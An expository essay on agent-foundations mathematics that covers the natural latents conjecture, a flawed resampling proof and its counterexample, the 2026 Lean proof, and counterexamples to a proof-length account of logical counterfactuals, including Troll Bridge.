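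An earlier paper by Wentworth, also titled *Natural Latents*, used the stochastic version and so guaranteed only that Bob's latent contains everything Alice's latent reveals about the observations. Wentworth and Lorell already knew that the deterministic version was cleaner, but they worried that it would apply to fewer systems. The deterministic version also has the advantage of uniqueness, since any two latents that meet its conditions approximately determine each other, by an argument in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*.

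Real systems meet these conditions only approximately, so the definition needs a measure of error. Wentworth and Lorell use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, D(P‖Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q), which is the average extra log loss from predicting with the distribution Q when outcomes follow P. To measure how badly a latent fails a condition, they compare the actual distribution P with a version Q altered to satisfy the condition. These divergences simplify to standard quantities in information theory. H(A∣B) is the uncertainty about A that remains for someone who knows B, and I(A;B∣C) is how much B reduces the uncertainty about A for someone who already knows C. Both are measured in nats, and a fair coin toss has ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of uncertainty.

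| Condition | Stochastic error | Deterministic error |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | I(X₁;X₂∣Λ) | I(X₁;X₂∣Λ) |
| Redundancy, X₁ is enough | I(Λ;X₂∣X₁) | H(Λ∣X₁) |
| Redundancy, X₂ is enough | I(Λ;X₁∣X₂) | H(Λ∣X₂) |

Alice's private coin adds nothing to the stochastic errors but adds 0.69 nats to each of the two deterministic redundancy errors.

### Why the exact case is easy

When all the errors are zero, the same systems have a natural latent under both versions. The following table gives the probability of each pair of observations in an invented system.

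| | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 2 | X₂ = 3 | X₂ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X₁ = 1** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| **X₁ = 2** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **X₁ = 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **X₁ = 4** | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The possible pairs form two blocks. Either observation alone reveals the block, and the two observations are independent within each block. The block's label is therefore a deterministic natural latent.

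Any system with an exact stochastic natural latent has this form. By redundancy, X₁ alone and X₂ alone give the same probabilities for Λ whenever their values can occur together. A chain of such pairs links all the values in a block, so they all give the same probabilities for Λ. Λ therefore carries no information about the observations beyond the block, and the rest of it is noise. Λ must also determine the block, because X₁ and X₂ each determine it and mediation makes them independent given Λ. The block label therefore carries the same information about the observations as Λ, without the noise, and is itself a natural latent.

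This argument fails if we move a probability of one in a million into one of the empty corners. That cell joins the two blocks, so the only label left is a constant. The proof no longer leads to the old label, even though that label is still almost perfect.

Approximate latents can also differ from blocks in another way. Suppose Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Given the bias, the batches are independent, and each batch gives nearly the same estimate of it, so the bias is an approximate stochastic natural latent. It isn't a deterministic one, because its later decimal places can't be determined from the tosses. Carol could instead record only whether heads or tails was more common in the first batch. This can be predicted very well from the second batch, with only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty left, but the record is too crude to make the batches independent.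 She has to keep enough digits of her estimate for mediation, but few enough for redundancy.

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that if a stochastic natural latent has errors of at most ε, then there is also a deterministic one with errors of at most a small multiple of ε. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof and said they might pay part of it for a counterexample.

### The theorem about resampling

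Four months later, Wentworth and Lorell thought they had solved it themselves. They published the first part of their proof on 21 August 2025 in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). The proof replaces Λ with a new latent Λ′, drawn from the distribution of Λ given X₂. Λ′ depends only on X₂, so X₁ can't add anything to what X₂ reveals about it, and one redundancy error is exactly zero. Their theorem was that if both redundancy errors of Λ are at most ε, the other redundancy error of Λ′ is at most 9ε. The proof had three steps.

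1. Replace Λ with a variable that equals Λ with probability p and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error, before and after resampling, by p. If the theorem had a counterexample, it would therefore also have one with errors as small as we like, so it is enough to prove the bound for tiny errors.
2. When the errors are tiny, replace D(P‖Q) with its second-order approximation, 2Σ(√P − √Q)². This is twice the square of an ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of square roots.
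3. Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour. Here the detour has three legs, each at most √(ε/2) long. The total is at most 3√(ε/2), and squaring and doubling it gives 9ε.

Wentworth and Lorell also searched numerically for the worst case. The largest error they found after resampling was about four times the sum of the two original errors, or 8ε, which was safely inside the bound. They presumed that the scatter in the plot came from the optimizer failing to find the maximum.

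The next day they published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where "∃" means "there exists". They used resampling to make one redundancy condition exact, then considered latents for which no error could be reduced without increasing another. They argued that the values of such a latent can be merged, without increasing any error, until it is a deterministic function of the observations. They closed the bounty, and in September they rewrote their main paper around the deterministic definition, since it no longer seemed less general.

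### A ratio that should have been impossible

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty themselves, as part of a project with the research group Dovetail. They decided instead to study the published proof and improve its bound. They first searched for numerical evidence that a tighter bound existed. The search found a distribution for which the error after resampling was more than ten times the larger of the two errors before resampling.

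They had checked the proof carefully and believed every step, so they assumed the program was wrong. One of them spent a full day looking for the error in the code. They then recalculated the example with sympy, a symbolic mathematics program that can work to any precision, which confirmed the ratio. They found the faulty step in the proof only after that. Wentworth replied that he and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, and had also dismissed them as numerical error.

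A smaller invented example shows how it can happen. Let X₁ and X₂ each be 0 or 1, and let Λ be heads or tails.

| Pair of observations | Probability | Λ | Λ′ after resampling from X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 0, X₂ = 0 | 1/2 | fair coin toss | (almost exactly) fair coin toss |
| X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0 | u | tails | (almost exactly) fair coin toss |
| X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 | 1/2 − u | tails | tails |

Suppose u is one in a million. Before resampling, X₁ contains all the information about Λ that the pair does, so one redundancy error is zero. For the other, someone who sees only X₂ = 0 expects a nearly fair coin, and is wrong only when the rare pair in the second row occurs. Λ is then certain to be tails, so the error in that case is ln 2 nats. Averaged over all cases, the error is about u ln 2, or 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

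After resampling, Λ′ is heads in half of the cases where the rare pair occurs. Someone who sees only X₁ = 1 gives heads a probability of one in a million, so each time heads appears, the log ratio is ln(0.5/0.000001) ≈ 13.1 nats. The error is now about 6.7 × 10⁻⁶, almost ten times what it was, and this ratio grows as the pair becomes rarer.

| u | Error before | Error after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
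| 10⁻² | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 2.1 × 10⁻² | 3.0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.4 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 |
| 10⁻¹² | 6.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 19.7 |

The ratio has no upper limit, because the penalty for the surprise grows with ln(1/u). The theorem assumed that every outcome has a positive probability, but we can satisfy that assumption by giving the impossible outcomes probabilities so small that the errors change by as little as we like. The table may also explain why the first numerical search was reassuring. As long as probabilities stay above about one in ten thousand, this family looks comfortably consistent with a bound of nine.

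The mistake in the proof was in how it combined steps 1 and 2. The second-order approximation is accurate if the ratio of P to Q is close to 1. Shrinking multiplies most of the probabilities in P and Q by the same factor, so their difference goes to zero while their ratio stays the same. Take an outcome with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.000001. Its contribution to the KL divergence is P ln(P/Q) − P + Q ≈ 6.1 (the last two terms cancel when summed over all outcomes), but the approximation gives 2(√P − √Q)² ≈ 1.0. Dividing both probabilities by a million makes both values a million times smaller, so the approximation is still too low by a factor of six. Wentworth first replied that the neglected terms might vanish anyway, since the expansion multiplies them by P. They do vanish, but no faster than the terms the proof kept.

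With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood strengthened their examples into a family in which the ratio grows without limit. One version used probabilities of 10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹, so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds 1 minus either of them to 1. Harwood and Gillen recall in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that a bug in sympy sometimes made it lose precision without warning, so they switched to Mathematica.

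### Changing the measure of error

The counterexample refuted the theorem about resampling and left a gap in the proof of the main conjecture. It didn't show that the conjecture was false or that anything was wrong with the definition of a natural latent, but Wentworth and Lorell suspected the definition anyway. They were soon more than 80% confident that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory, and one of their two plans was to look for a different measure of error.

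Their first idea was to ignore the latent and compare only the predictions that two distributions make about X₁ and X₂, which is appealing because agents ultimately care about observations. Ignoring the latent makes the stochastic redundancy conditions trivial, because the altered distribution for redundancy keeps the actual probabilities of X₁ and X₂ and changes only how Λ depends on them. Without Λ, the two distributions are identical and every latent has zero error. Gillen and Harwood asked about this, and Wentworth and Lorell agreed that this form of the idea did not work for redundancy.

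They also investigated how much of the argument holds under KL divergence. One conjecture was that if we alter a distribution to satisfy one condition and then alter the result to satisfy another, the total error is at most a fixed multiple of the separate errors. Lorell refuted the most general version numerically, but he and Wentworth found a proof for the two redundancy conditions after some discussion with a language model. Let Q and S be the versions of P altered to satisfy each redundancy condition separately, and let R be the version altered for both in turn. Then D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S). This is compatible with the counterexample because all three errors are averages over the original distribution P. The failed theorem was about an average over the resampled distribution, where a previously impossible outcome may be merely rare.

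On 31 October 2025, Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a version of the theorem with a new measure. The *Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence* compares each of two distributions with their average M:

JS(P‖Q) = ½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2.

If P gives an outcome a probability of 0.5 and Q gives it almost none, their average M still gives it about 0.25. No outcome can therefore be very surprising under M, and JS divergence never exceeds ln 2. Its square root is a true distance, so the triangle inequality holds for errors of every size, and the proof needs neither the shrinking nor the approximation.

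Suppose we resample from X₁. Let ε₁ be the original error of the redundancy condition that resampling makes exact, ε₂ the original error of the other redundancy condition, and ε₃ the original mediation error. After resampling, the second redundancy error is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)², and the mediation error is at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₃)². If all the original errors equal ε, both bounds are 9ε. The constant is 9 again because the argument again adds three distances of √ε and squares the sum. In the invented example above, the JS error rises from about 0.22u to 0.39u, a factor of about 1.8 however small u is.

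Lorell tested these bounds on systems of three binary variables, both at random and with an optimizer that searched for violations, and found none. A reader who had noticed that the previous theorem failed asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to write another search. That search also found no violations, but the reader said they had not read the code.

Lorell was unsure whether to adopt the new measure. He and Wentworth had good intuitions about KL divergence, but JS divergence looked rather ad hoc to him. If someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two distributions and then draws a sample from the chosen one, the JS divergence is how much the sample reveals about the result of the toss. Lorell wanted a firmer reason than this interpretation to prefer JS divergence.

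One reader thought that anyone who wishes KL divergence were symmetric is using the wrong tool. It measures the loss from modelling a true distribution with a false one, so it should treat the two differently. Another asked what this means for subjective probabilities, where neither distribution is "true". A third defended KL divergence specifically for natural latents. The theory is supposed to explain why different minds arrive at the same concepts, and KL divergence measures how much worse a mind predicts and compresses when it uses an inaccurate model. On this view, an agent in the invented example really would do much worse if it treated a one-in-a-million event as a coin toss or the reverse, and a measure that caps the loss leaves out something that matters. I find this the most persuasive of the three, because it connects the measure to the intended notion and doesn't depend on which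 theorems are easy to prove.

### Was the main conjecture still true?

Refuting the conjecture would have been harder than refuting the theorem. The theorem specified how to construct the new latent, so one bad distribution was enough. The conjecture says only that *some* good deterministic latent exists, so a counterexample needs a distribution for which every deterministic latent is bad. During the bounty, one person proposed a distribution for which seven simple deterministic latents all had errors more than five times the stochastic error. An eighth, which the first list had omitted, brought the factor down to about 2.5. (The same person found other distributions where the ratio stayed above five for all the latents on the longer list, but the list was still incomplete.)

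In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood pointed out that two simple kinds of deterministic latent are always available. A constant latent satisfies redundancy perfectly and has a mediation error of I(X₁;X₂), which is small if the observations are nearly independent. A copy of X₁ satisfies mediation perfectly and has a redundancy error of H(X₁∣X₂), which is small if X₂ nearly determines X₁. A copy of X₂ works the same way, with a redundancy error of H(X₂∣X₁). So there is always a deterministic latent whose largest error is at most the minimum of I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁∣X₂) and H(X₂∣X₁). The conjecture would follow if the largest error of every stochastic latent were at least some fixed fraction of that minimum.

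A reader showed with a counterexample that this is false. Let X₁ and X₂ be strings of random bits whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. All three quantities equal half the length of a string, so they can be as large as we like, yet the shared half is an exact natural latent. The example is consistent with the conjecture, since the shared half is deterministic, but it rules out a proof that uses only constants and copies.

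Meanwhile, the numerical evidence favoured the conjecture. Harwood and Gillen compared the sum of the three errors for the best deterministic latent with the same sum for the best stochastic one. The worst ratio was about 1.82 for pairs of binary variables with equal chances of 0 and 1. For variables with three values it was about 1.79, apart from a few higher results that turned out to be optimizer failures. They had no general proof, but wrote that an automated theorem prover might find one within a year or two, and that the problem would make a good test case.

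### The proof of August 2026

On 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof in the proof assistant Lean. For any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic function Γ of the observables such that, for every latent Λ,

I(X₁;X₂∣Γ) + H(Γ∣X₁) + H(Γ∣X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁;X₂∣Λ) + I(Λ;X₁∣X₂) + I(Λ;X₂∣X₁)],

where C is the same constant for every distribution. These are the original errors, based on KL divergence, and the original stochastic and deterministic conditions. The proof puts C at 1771.

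Lorell had spent about a month trying different ways to formalize the problem and prove it in Lean with the latest language models. He did not write the proof out in prose, joking that it was unfit for even impolite company. Another reader had tried the same thing with Claude Fable, also from Anthropic. After about two weeks, the model had produced a purported proof of a similar result with a large constant, but it had found and fixed flaws dozens of times, and the reader could no longer tell how much of it was valid. The reader gave up after another week of formalization, which had always seemed a few sessions from completion.

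A correct Lean proof can still prove the wrong statement, so other people checked the statement. One of them had already formalized the conjecture independently, without AI. This person wrote a short piece of code that turned Lorell's proof into a proof of the independent version, then ran the result through a checker that is less likely than Lean's usual one to accept an invalid proof. Someone else read the main definitions and found them correct. Together, these checks are unusually good evidence against a misstatement, and they didn't require anyone to follow the proof.

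Such checks soon proved necessary. A reader used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to extend the result to any number of observables, then read the formal statements and declared them correct. The reader later noticed that the result covered only a weaker kind of redundancy, in which all the observables but one are enough to recover the latent. The intended kind requires each observable to be enough on its own. Lean had accepted the proof despite this mismatch. A later version covered both kinds.

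Others then reduced the constant. Claude Fable got it down to 698, and a later contribution reached 96. Lorell had guessed from repeated numerical tests that the true constant was about 1.838, but a reader posted a Lean project that puts it at 1.948 or higher. The searches had again missed the worst distributions, though this time by a small margin.

The constant C determines how small the stochastic errors must be for the theorem to be useful. For two binary observables, a constant latent always has a total error of at most ln 2. With C = 1771, the theorem improves on that bound only when the stochastic errors add up to less than about 0.0004 nats. With C = 96, the threshold is about 0.007 nats.

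### A counterexample from Claude Opus 5

One reader disliked that the theorem adds the errors together, since a deterministic latent could then satisfy the inequality by having less redundancy error and more mediation error than the stochastic latent. The reader preferred a stronger conjecture, in which the deterministic latent must have no more mediation error than the stochastic one, and redundancy errors at most a constant times as large. Another reader, who said the matter was over their head, posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5, a more recent Anthropic model.

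Let X₁ be a fair coin toss, and let X₂ be a copy of X₁ that is wrong with probability q, where q is between 0 and 1/2. The stochastic latent Λ copies X₁ with probability t and is otherwise blank. Let h(q) be the uncertainty H(X₁∣X₂). Λ has the following errors.

- When Λ is blank it explains nothing, and when it copies X₁ it explains everything. The mediation error is therefore (1 − t) × I(X₁;X₂).
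- Someone who knows X₂ gains h(q) by learning X₁ when Λ is a copy, and nothing when it is blank. That redundancy error is t × h(q).
- Someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about Λ from X₂, so the other redundancy error is zero.

A deterministic latent gives each of the four possible pairs a label. If all four labels are the same, the latent is constant and its mediation error is I(X₁;X₂), which is slightly more than the stronger conjecture allows. So the labels must differ somewhere. The pairs can be arranged in a ring, (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0) and back to (0,0), so that neighbours share the value of either X₁ or X₂. Whenever two neighbours have different labels, the shared value alone doesn't determine the label, and this adds h(q)/2 to the sum of the redundancy errors. The label must change at least twice around the ring, because it has to return to its starting value. So the redundancy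 errors add up to at least h(q), and a copy of X₁ achieves exactly that.

The ratio of the deterministic redundancy errors to the stochastic ones is therefore at least h(q)/(t × h(q)) = 1/t, which grows without limit as t approaches zero. No constant works, and the stronger conjecture is false. With q = 0.1 and t = 0.01, the errors in nats are:

| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors | Total |
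|---|---|---|---|
| Λ, usually blank | 0.3644 | 0.0033 | 0.3676 |
| Constant | 0.3681 | 0 | 0.3681 |
| Copy of X₁ | 0 | 0.3251 | 0.3251 |

The constant latent exceeds the limit on mediation error by only 0.0037 nats, and replacing it with a copy gives a hundred times the redundancy error of Λ. Claude's reply also explained why this happens. A stochastic latent can choose at random between two deterministic latents and so achieve any compromise between their errors, which a deterministic latent cannot do.

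The reply then proposed two repairs. One allows the deterministic latent a mediation error up to some fixed multiple of the stochastic one, say twice as much. In this example, the constant latent is then acceptable unless t is greater than 1/2, so the ratio stays below 2. The other keeps the sum but gives the mediation error any positive weight w. The example can't refute that version either, because the weighted total for Λ is an average of the totals for the constant and the copy, so it is never less than the smaller of the two. Both repairs survive this family of examples, but the reply offered no proof of either. The reader who had proposed the stronger conjecture agreed that it was false and was already considering a weaker version.

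### Whether the definition had to change

A lemma about one way of constructing the deterministic latent was false, but the definition did not have to change. Resampling can still increase the error without limit under KL divergence. The conjecture that seemed to depend on resampling is nevertheless true, at least for two finite observables.

This was much less clear in October 2025. The move to JS divergence was better than monster-barring, because Lorell didn't choose it merely to exclude Gillen and Harwood's distributions. The proof needed errors that obey a triangle inequality, and JS divergence provides them, so the revised notion of an approximate natural latent would have been a proof-generated definition in Lakatos's sense. But KL divergence was already justified as a measure of how much is lost by using the wrong model. As Werndl's account would suggest, the failed proof didn't weaken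 that justification, so abandoning KL divergence because of the counterexample would have meant giving up a meaningful measure for convenience.

The counterexample did show that, under this definition, an operation that is harmless to an exact natural latent can substantially degrade an approximate one. Resampling can do this when some combinations of observations are rare. An agent that replaces a shared concept with its best guess from one source of evidence may end up with a much worse concept by the standard it started with.

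Nobody has yet drawn a comparable lesson from the 2026 proof, which is too hard to read to show why the theorem is true. When a reader asked whether the proof was so difficult because a simpler theory was missing or because the conjecture was somehow unnatural, Lorell had no idea. He hopes a shorter proof will make the answer clear.

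## Defining counterfactuals by proof length

The counterexample to the resampling theorem was a set of probabilities, so checking the arithmetic was enough to confirm it. A counterexample from decision theory is harder to interpret. Nobody disputes its derivation, but it refutes the proposed account of counterfactuals only if we also judge that the derived conclusion is wrong.

The definition is meant to capture what would happen if an agent took a certain action. An agent that compares its options needs an answer for each of them, although it will take only one. This is difficult for an agent that can reason about its own program, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If the agent can prove that it won't take an action, it can also prove that if it takes the action it will become rich, and that if it takes the action it will be ruined.

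Suppose a program must choose between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note. It first searches for a proof that taking the ten would leave it with nothing. If there is one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let S be the sentence "if the program takes the ten, it gets nothing". If S has a proof, the program takes the five, and S is then true because the program doesn't take the ten. So if S is provable, S is true. *Löb's theorem* states that if a system like ordinary arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S. So there is a proof of S, and the program takes the five.

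Every step of this is valid, but it is a mistake to read the "if" in S as a claim about what would happen. The program needs a *logical counterfactual*, an account of what would follow from A even when A is provably false.

### A conjecture about the shortest proof

Scott Garrabrant proposed a partial answer at a 2015 decision theory workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. He conjectured that B is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of A if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B".

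This gives the right result for the two notes. "Taking the ten implies getting ten" follows directly from the payoffs, while the proof of S is longer because it goes through Löb's theorem. More generally, a proof that relies on the action not being taken has to show first that the agent won't take it, which is often harder than working out what the action does.

Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false. After many failed attempts to find a good counterexample, they began to call it "the trolljecture". The conjecture gives only a sufficient condition, so it isn't a complete definition. Garrabrant also deliberately left three of its terms informal: "legitimate counterfactual consequence", "much shorter" and "length of the shortest proof". He left the proof system unspecified to exclude counterexamples in which "A implies not B" has no proof in the usual axioms but a very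 short one in a stronger system, and that short proof is the only reason for rejecting B.

### Eisenstat's agent

Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample, which he presents in simplified form in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The counterexample uses *Peano arithmetic* (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and two idealized programs that refer to each other.

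- The universe, U(), pays 5 for action 2. For action 1 it pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't.
- The agent, A(), takes action 1 if PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10". Otherwise it takes action 2.

PA proves that action 1 yields 0, even though the agent's rule looks sensible. Action 2 is certain to yield 5, so the agent needs to know only whether action 1 is certain to yield 10. For the proof, let C be the claim that A() = 1 and U() is not 0.

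1. Assume C, in addition to the axioms of PA.
2. If PA were inconsistent, action 1 would pay 0, which contradicts C. So PA is consistent.
3. The agent takes action 1 only if the proof it is looking for exists. So PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 10".
4. Whenever PA proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. So PA proves that the agent's search succeeds, and therefore that A() = 1.
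5. By lines 3 and 4, PA proves U() = 10. If it also proved "A() = 1 implies U() = 0", it would prove U() = 0 as well and be inconsistent. By line 2 it is consistent, so it does not prove that implication.
6. If a system doesn't prove a statement, we can add the statement's negation without creating a contradiction. The negation of "A() = 1 implies U() = 0" is C. So PA together with C is consistent.
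7. Lines 1 to 6 therefore use PA and C to prove that PA together with C is consistent. According to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So PA together with C is inconsistent.
8. PA therefore proves that C is false, which means that it proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 0".

PA does not prove the opposite implication, "A() = 1 implies U() is not 0". By Gödel's theorem again, PA can't prove its own consistency, so some structure satisfies all the axioms of PA and also the statement "PA is inconsistent". An inconsistent system proves everything, so in that structure the agent's search succeeds, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 0.

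One implication therefore has a proof and the other has none. However we interpret "much shorter", the conjecture implies that the agent would get 0 if it took action 1. By the same reasoning, it implies that PA would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1.

Intuitively, the answer should be 10. PA is consistent, as nearly every mathematician believes, and the universe pays 10 for action 1 when PA is consistent. Choosing one action over another shouldn't change what follows from the axioms of arithmetic. Eisenstat adds that we needn't be sure of this. Even someone who gave some probability to each answer should be surprised by a notion of counterfactual that is certain of 0. (What actually happens is not in doubt. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, because if its search had succeeded, action 1 would have had to pay both 10 and 0.)

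The argument so far compares a proof with no proof at all. To compare a short proof with a long one, the *Counterexample* limits the agent's search to proofs of at most length n. The derivation above still works, and its length grows only in proportion to log n. This is plausible because the proof has to include the number n, which takes about log n digits to write, but doesn't have to carry out the search. PA can now also prove "A() = 1 implies U() = 10" by running the whole search, finding nothing, and concluding that A() = 1 is false. But that proof must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. By choosing a large n, we can make the ratio between the two lengths as large as we like.

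Benja Fallenstein pointed to a related counterexample that doesn't involve consistency. Action 2 again yields 5. Action 1 yields 0 if PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, and 10 otherwise. For a standard proof-searching agent, PA again proves that action 1 yields 0.

### The revived version

PA alone can't prove that action 1 yields 10, but if we add the axiom that PA is consistent, the proof takes only a few lines. That short proof is why most people answer 10. So on a strict reading, given Garrabrant's reason for not fixing a proof system, the conjecture already excluded Eisenstat's counterexample. This wouldn't be monster-barring, because the exclusion came before the counterexample. However, the conjecture didn't specify which stronger systems to allow.

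*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, which grew out of a conversation with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later MIRI workshop, makes the extra axiom explicit. It defines the *distance* from a set of axioms to a statement as the length of the shortest proof of the statement from those axioms, or infinity if there is none. If B has distance d and "not B" has distance d′, B gets the value d′/(d + d′), which plays the role of a probability. For example, if the shortest proof of B has length 100 and the shortest proof of "not B" has length 9,900, B gets 0.99.

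The axioms can contradict each other. In Eisenstat's case they are PA, the statement that PA is consistent, and A() = 1. PA proves that A() = 1 implies that PA is inconsistent, so these axioms prove everything, including U() = 10 and U() = 0. But the proof of U() = 10 is shorter, because it only requires looking up what U() returns when PA is consistent and the agent takes action 1. A proof of U() = 0 apparently has to go through Gödel's theorem. The value of U() = 10 is therefore close to 1, which matches intuition.

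This is a better repair than a clause banning agents who reason about consistency, because it identifies what the original comparison left out and also handles Fallenstein's example. But *Revisited* acknowledges several limits. The values concern what an outside observer should conclude, not how an agent should choose. They also stay away from 0 and 1 whenever the axioms quickly lead to a contradiction. This may be reasonable, since a mathematician can say a fair amount about how mathematics would look if Fermat's last theorem were false, but very little about a world in which a trivial falsehood held. However, the values don't reflect the fact that mathematicians reasoned sensibly with naive set theory before Russell showed that it led to a contradiction in a few steps.

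Eisenstat refuted this version too. He later said there was nothing deep about his counterexample, because it is easy to produce statements that are hard to evaluate. An invented example shows why such statements are a problem. Let X be the claim that some enormous logic puzzle has a solution. Suppose X is false, but any proof of this is extremely long. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves X, and action 2 otherwise. Action 1 yields 10 if X is true and 0 if it is false.

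No solution exists, so action 1 should pay 0. But adding the axioms that PA is consistent and that A() = 1 allows a short proof that it pays 10. Since the agent took action 1, PA proves X. If X were false, PA could also prove that by checking every possible solution, which would make it inconsistent. So X is true and action 1 pays 10. Any proof of 0 is longer because it has to deal with the puzzle itself. Comparing distances therefore gives 10, and the agent's action seems to have created a solution to the puzzle.

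In both cases, the short proof starts from the action and derives what must have led to it. Adding the consistency of PA as an axiom had removed one way of doing this but left others. *Counterfactual Induction* still used the general idea later, building counterfactuals based on proof length into a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

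### The same derivation on a bridge

Eisenstat's result is now better known through *Troll Bridge*, a decision problem originally designed as an objection to counterfactuals based on proof length. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or take a worse route for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. In the simplest version, the troll does this exactly when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

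The agent searches for proofs of each action's payoff and takes the action with the best payoff it can prove. Suppose it has a proof that crossing yields −10, but crosses anyway. It must then also have a proof that crossing yields something better. This makes PA inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing does yield −10. Hence if "crossing yields −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable, and the agent stays off the bridge.

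An agent that acts only on proofs has a good reason not to cross, since it can't prove that PA is consistent, but its certainty that the bridge would explode is strange. *Troll Bridge* therefore also gives a version in which the agent weighs probabilities, where the decision itself looks wrong. This agent follows a *chicken rule*, which makes it take any action that it is certain it won't take, to prevent spurious proofs like the one about the ten-dollar note. Here the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the rule. The agent concludes from a similar derivation that crossing would end in an explosion, so it stays off the bridge even if the loss from an explosion is only 0.000001 and the gain from a safe crossing is 10. A version that learns from experience may cross safely many times, then find the proof and stop crossing.

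The chicken rule prevents one kind of bad proof but allows another. Dropping it would bring back the spurious proofs, which are much more common.

### Is 0 the wrong answer?

All of these counterexamples rely on a judgement that the derived consequence isn't a real one. Eisenstat's first version used a more complicated agent, and he said he had no good feel for why it reasoned as it did and couldn't yet say whether its reasoning was legitimate. He defended the judgement only after he simplified the agent and could see which step was wrong.

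That step is line 3, where we infer from the agent's action that its proof search succeeded. The search causes the action, so this inference goes from effect to cause. It is valid, but it isn't how we work out what would happen if the agent acted differently. Eisenstat compares the problem to *graph surgery*, a method for causal models in which arrows link causes to effects. To find the consequences of setting a variable, we cut the arrows that lead into it and follow only those that lead out. For example, we learn nothing about the weather by moving a barometer's needle by hand.

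Lakatos recommended this kind of diagnosis, but here it doesn't lead to lemma-incorporation. The natural condition to add would be that a proof must never reason backwards from an action to its causes. Stating that formally would require an account of which mathematical facts cause which others, and nobody has one. Eisenstat himself later doubted that such facts have an objective order. It seemed absurd to him that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122.

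One reader accepted the conclusion of the backwards reasoning. The counterexample to the revived version didn't trouble this reader at first, because the payoff of 10 seemed to follow clearly from the assumptions. The reader then noticed that the same kind of backwards reasoning had refuted the original conjecture, and considered instead replacing the agent's program with the action wherever the program appears in the universe, then computing the payoff. But this fails if the universe also contains a different program that checks the same mathematical facts, since that program's behaviour wouldn't change. The reader thought that handling related programs requires reasoning at least a little way back from an action to the facts behind it. The reader therefore kept the conjecture as the best available candidate and found its answer intuitively correct.

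*Troll Bridge* prompted a similar disagreement. One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane: if it crossed, it must have proved that crossing was safe, and therefore proved its own consistency, which would make it inconsistent. The author compared this to a chess player who rejects a brilliant queen sacrifice because only bad players put their queen in danger, and a bad player would bungle the moves that follow. After some discussion, the author conceded that it can be reasonable to take a foolish-looking move as a sign of further mistakes, but still objected to thinking a move foolish *only* because of the mistakes one would expect after it. The author also agreed that the argument against proof-based agents depends almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for them to think that they control the consistency of PA.

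Another reader's suggestion seems to resolve much of this. Someone who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge *should* infer that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but the agent shouldn't compare its options that way. So Eisenstat's counterexample leaves "A() = 1 implies U() = 0" intact as a guide to what an observer should conclude, but counts against using the implication to choose actions, which is what counterfactuals were wanted for.

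*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* treats the problem as mostly settled, although some of the mathematics remains to be worked out. Its author explains in the discussion of Troll Bridge that, on this view, agents should learn counterfactuals from experience instead of deducing them. An agent that has often crossed similar bridges safely would expect to cross safely again, even if a proof implied otherwise. One reader worried about an agent that ignores what it can prove, and the author agreed that the agent must do this in order to cross.

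### Can a counterexample bind an informal notion?

People disagree about verdicts in other fields, such as the theory of causation, but here it isn't even clear that there is a definite notion to get wrong. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair describes work of this kind as neither ordinary mathematics nor ordinary science. Mathematicians may study any axioms they like, while agent theorists want to understand something real. Agent theorists work almost entirely with mathematics, but they are still working out which mathematical objects are right. Altair doesn't think experiments would help him, because he believes what researchers already know contains the answers, just as axioms and definitions already settle whether a conjecture is true. He hopes agency will turn out to be like computation, which Alan Turing defined in 1936 without experiments.

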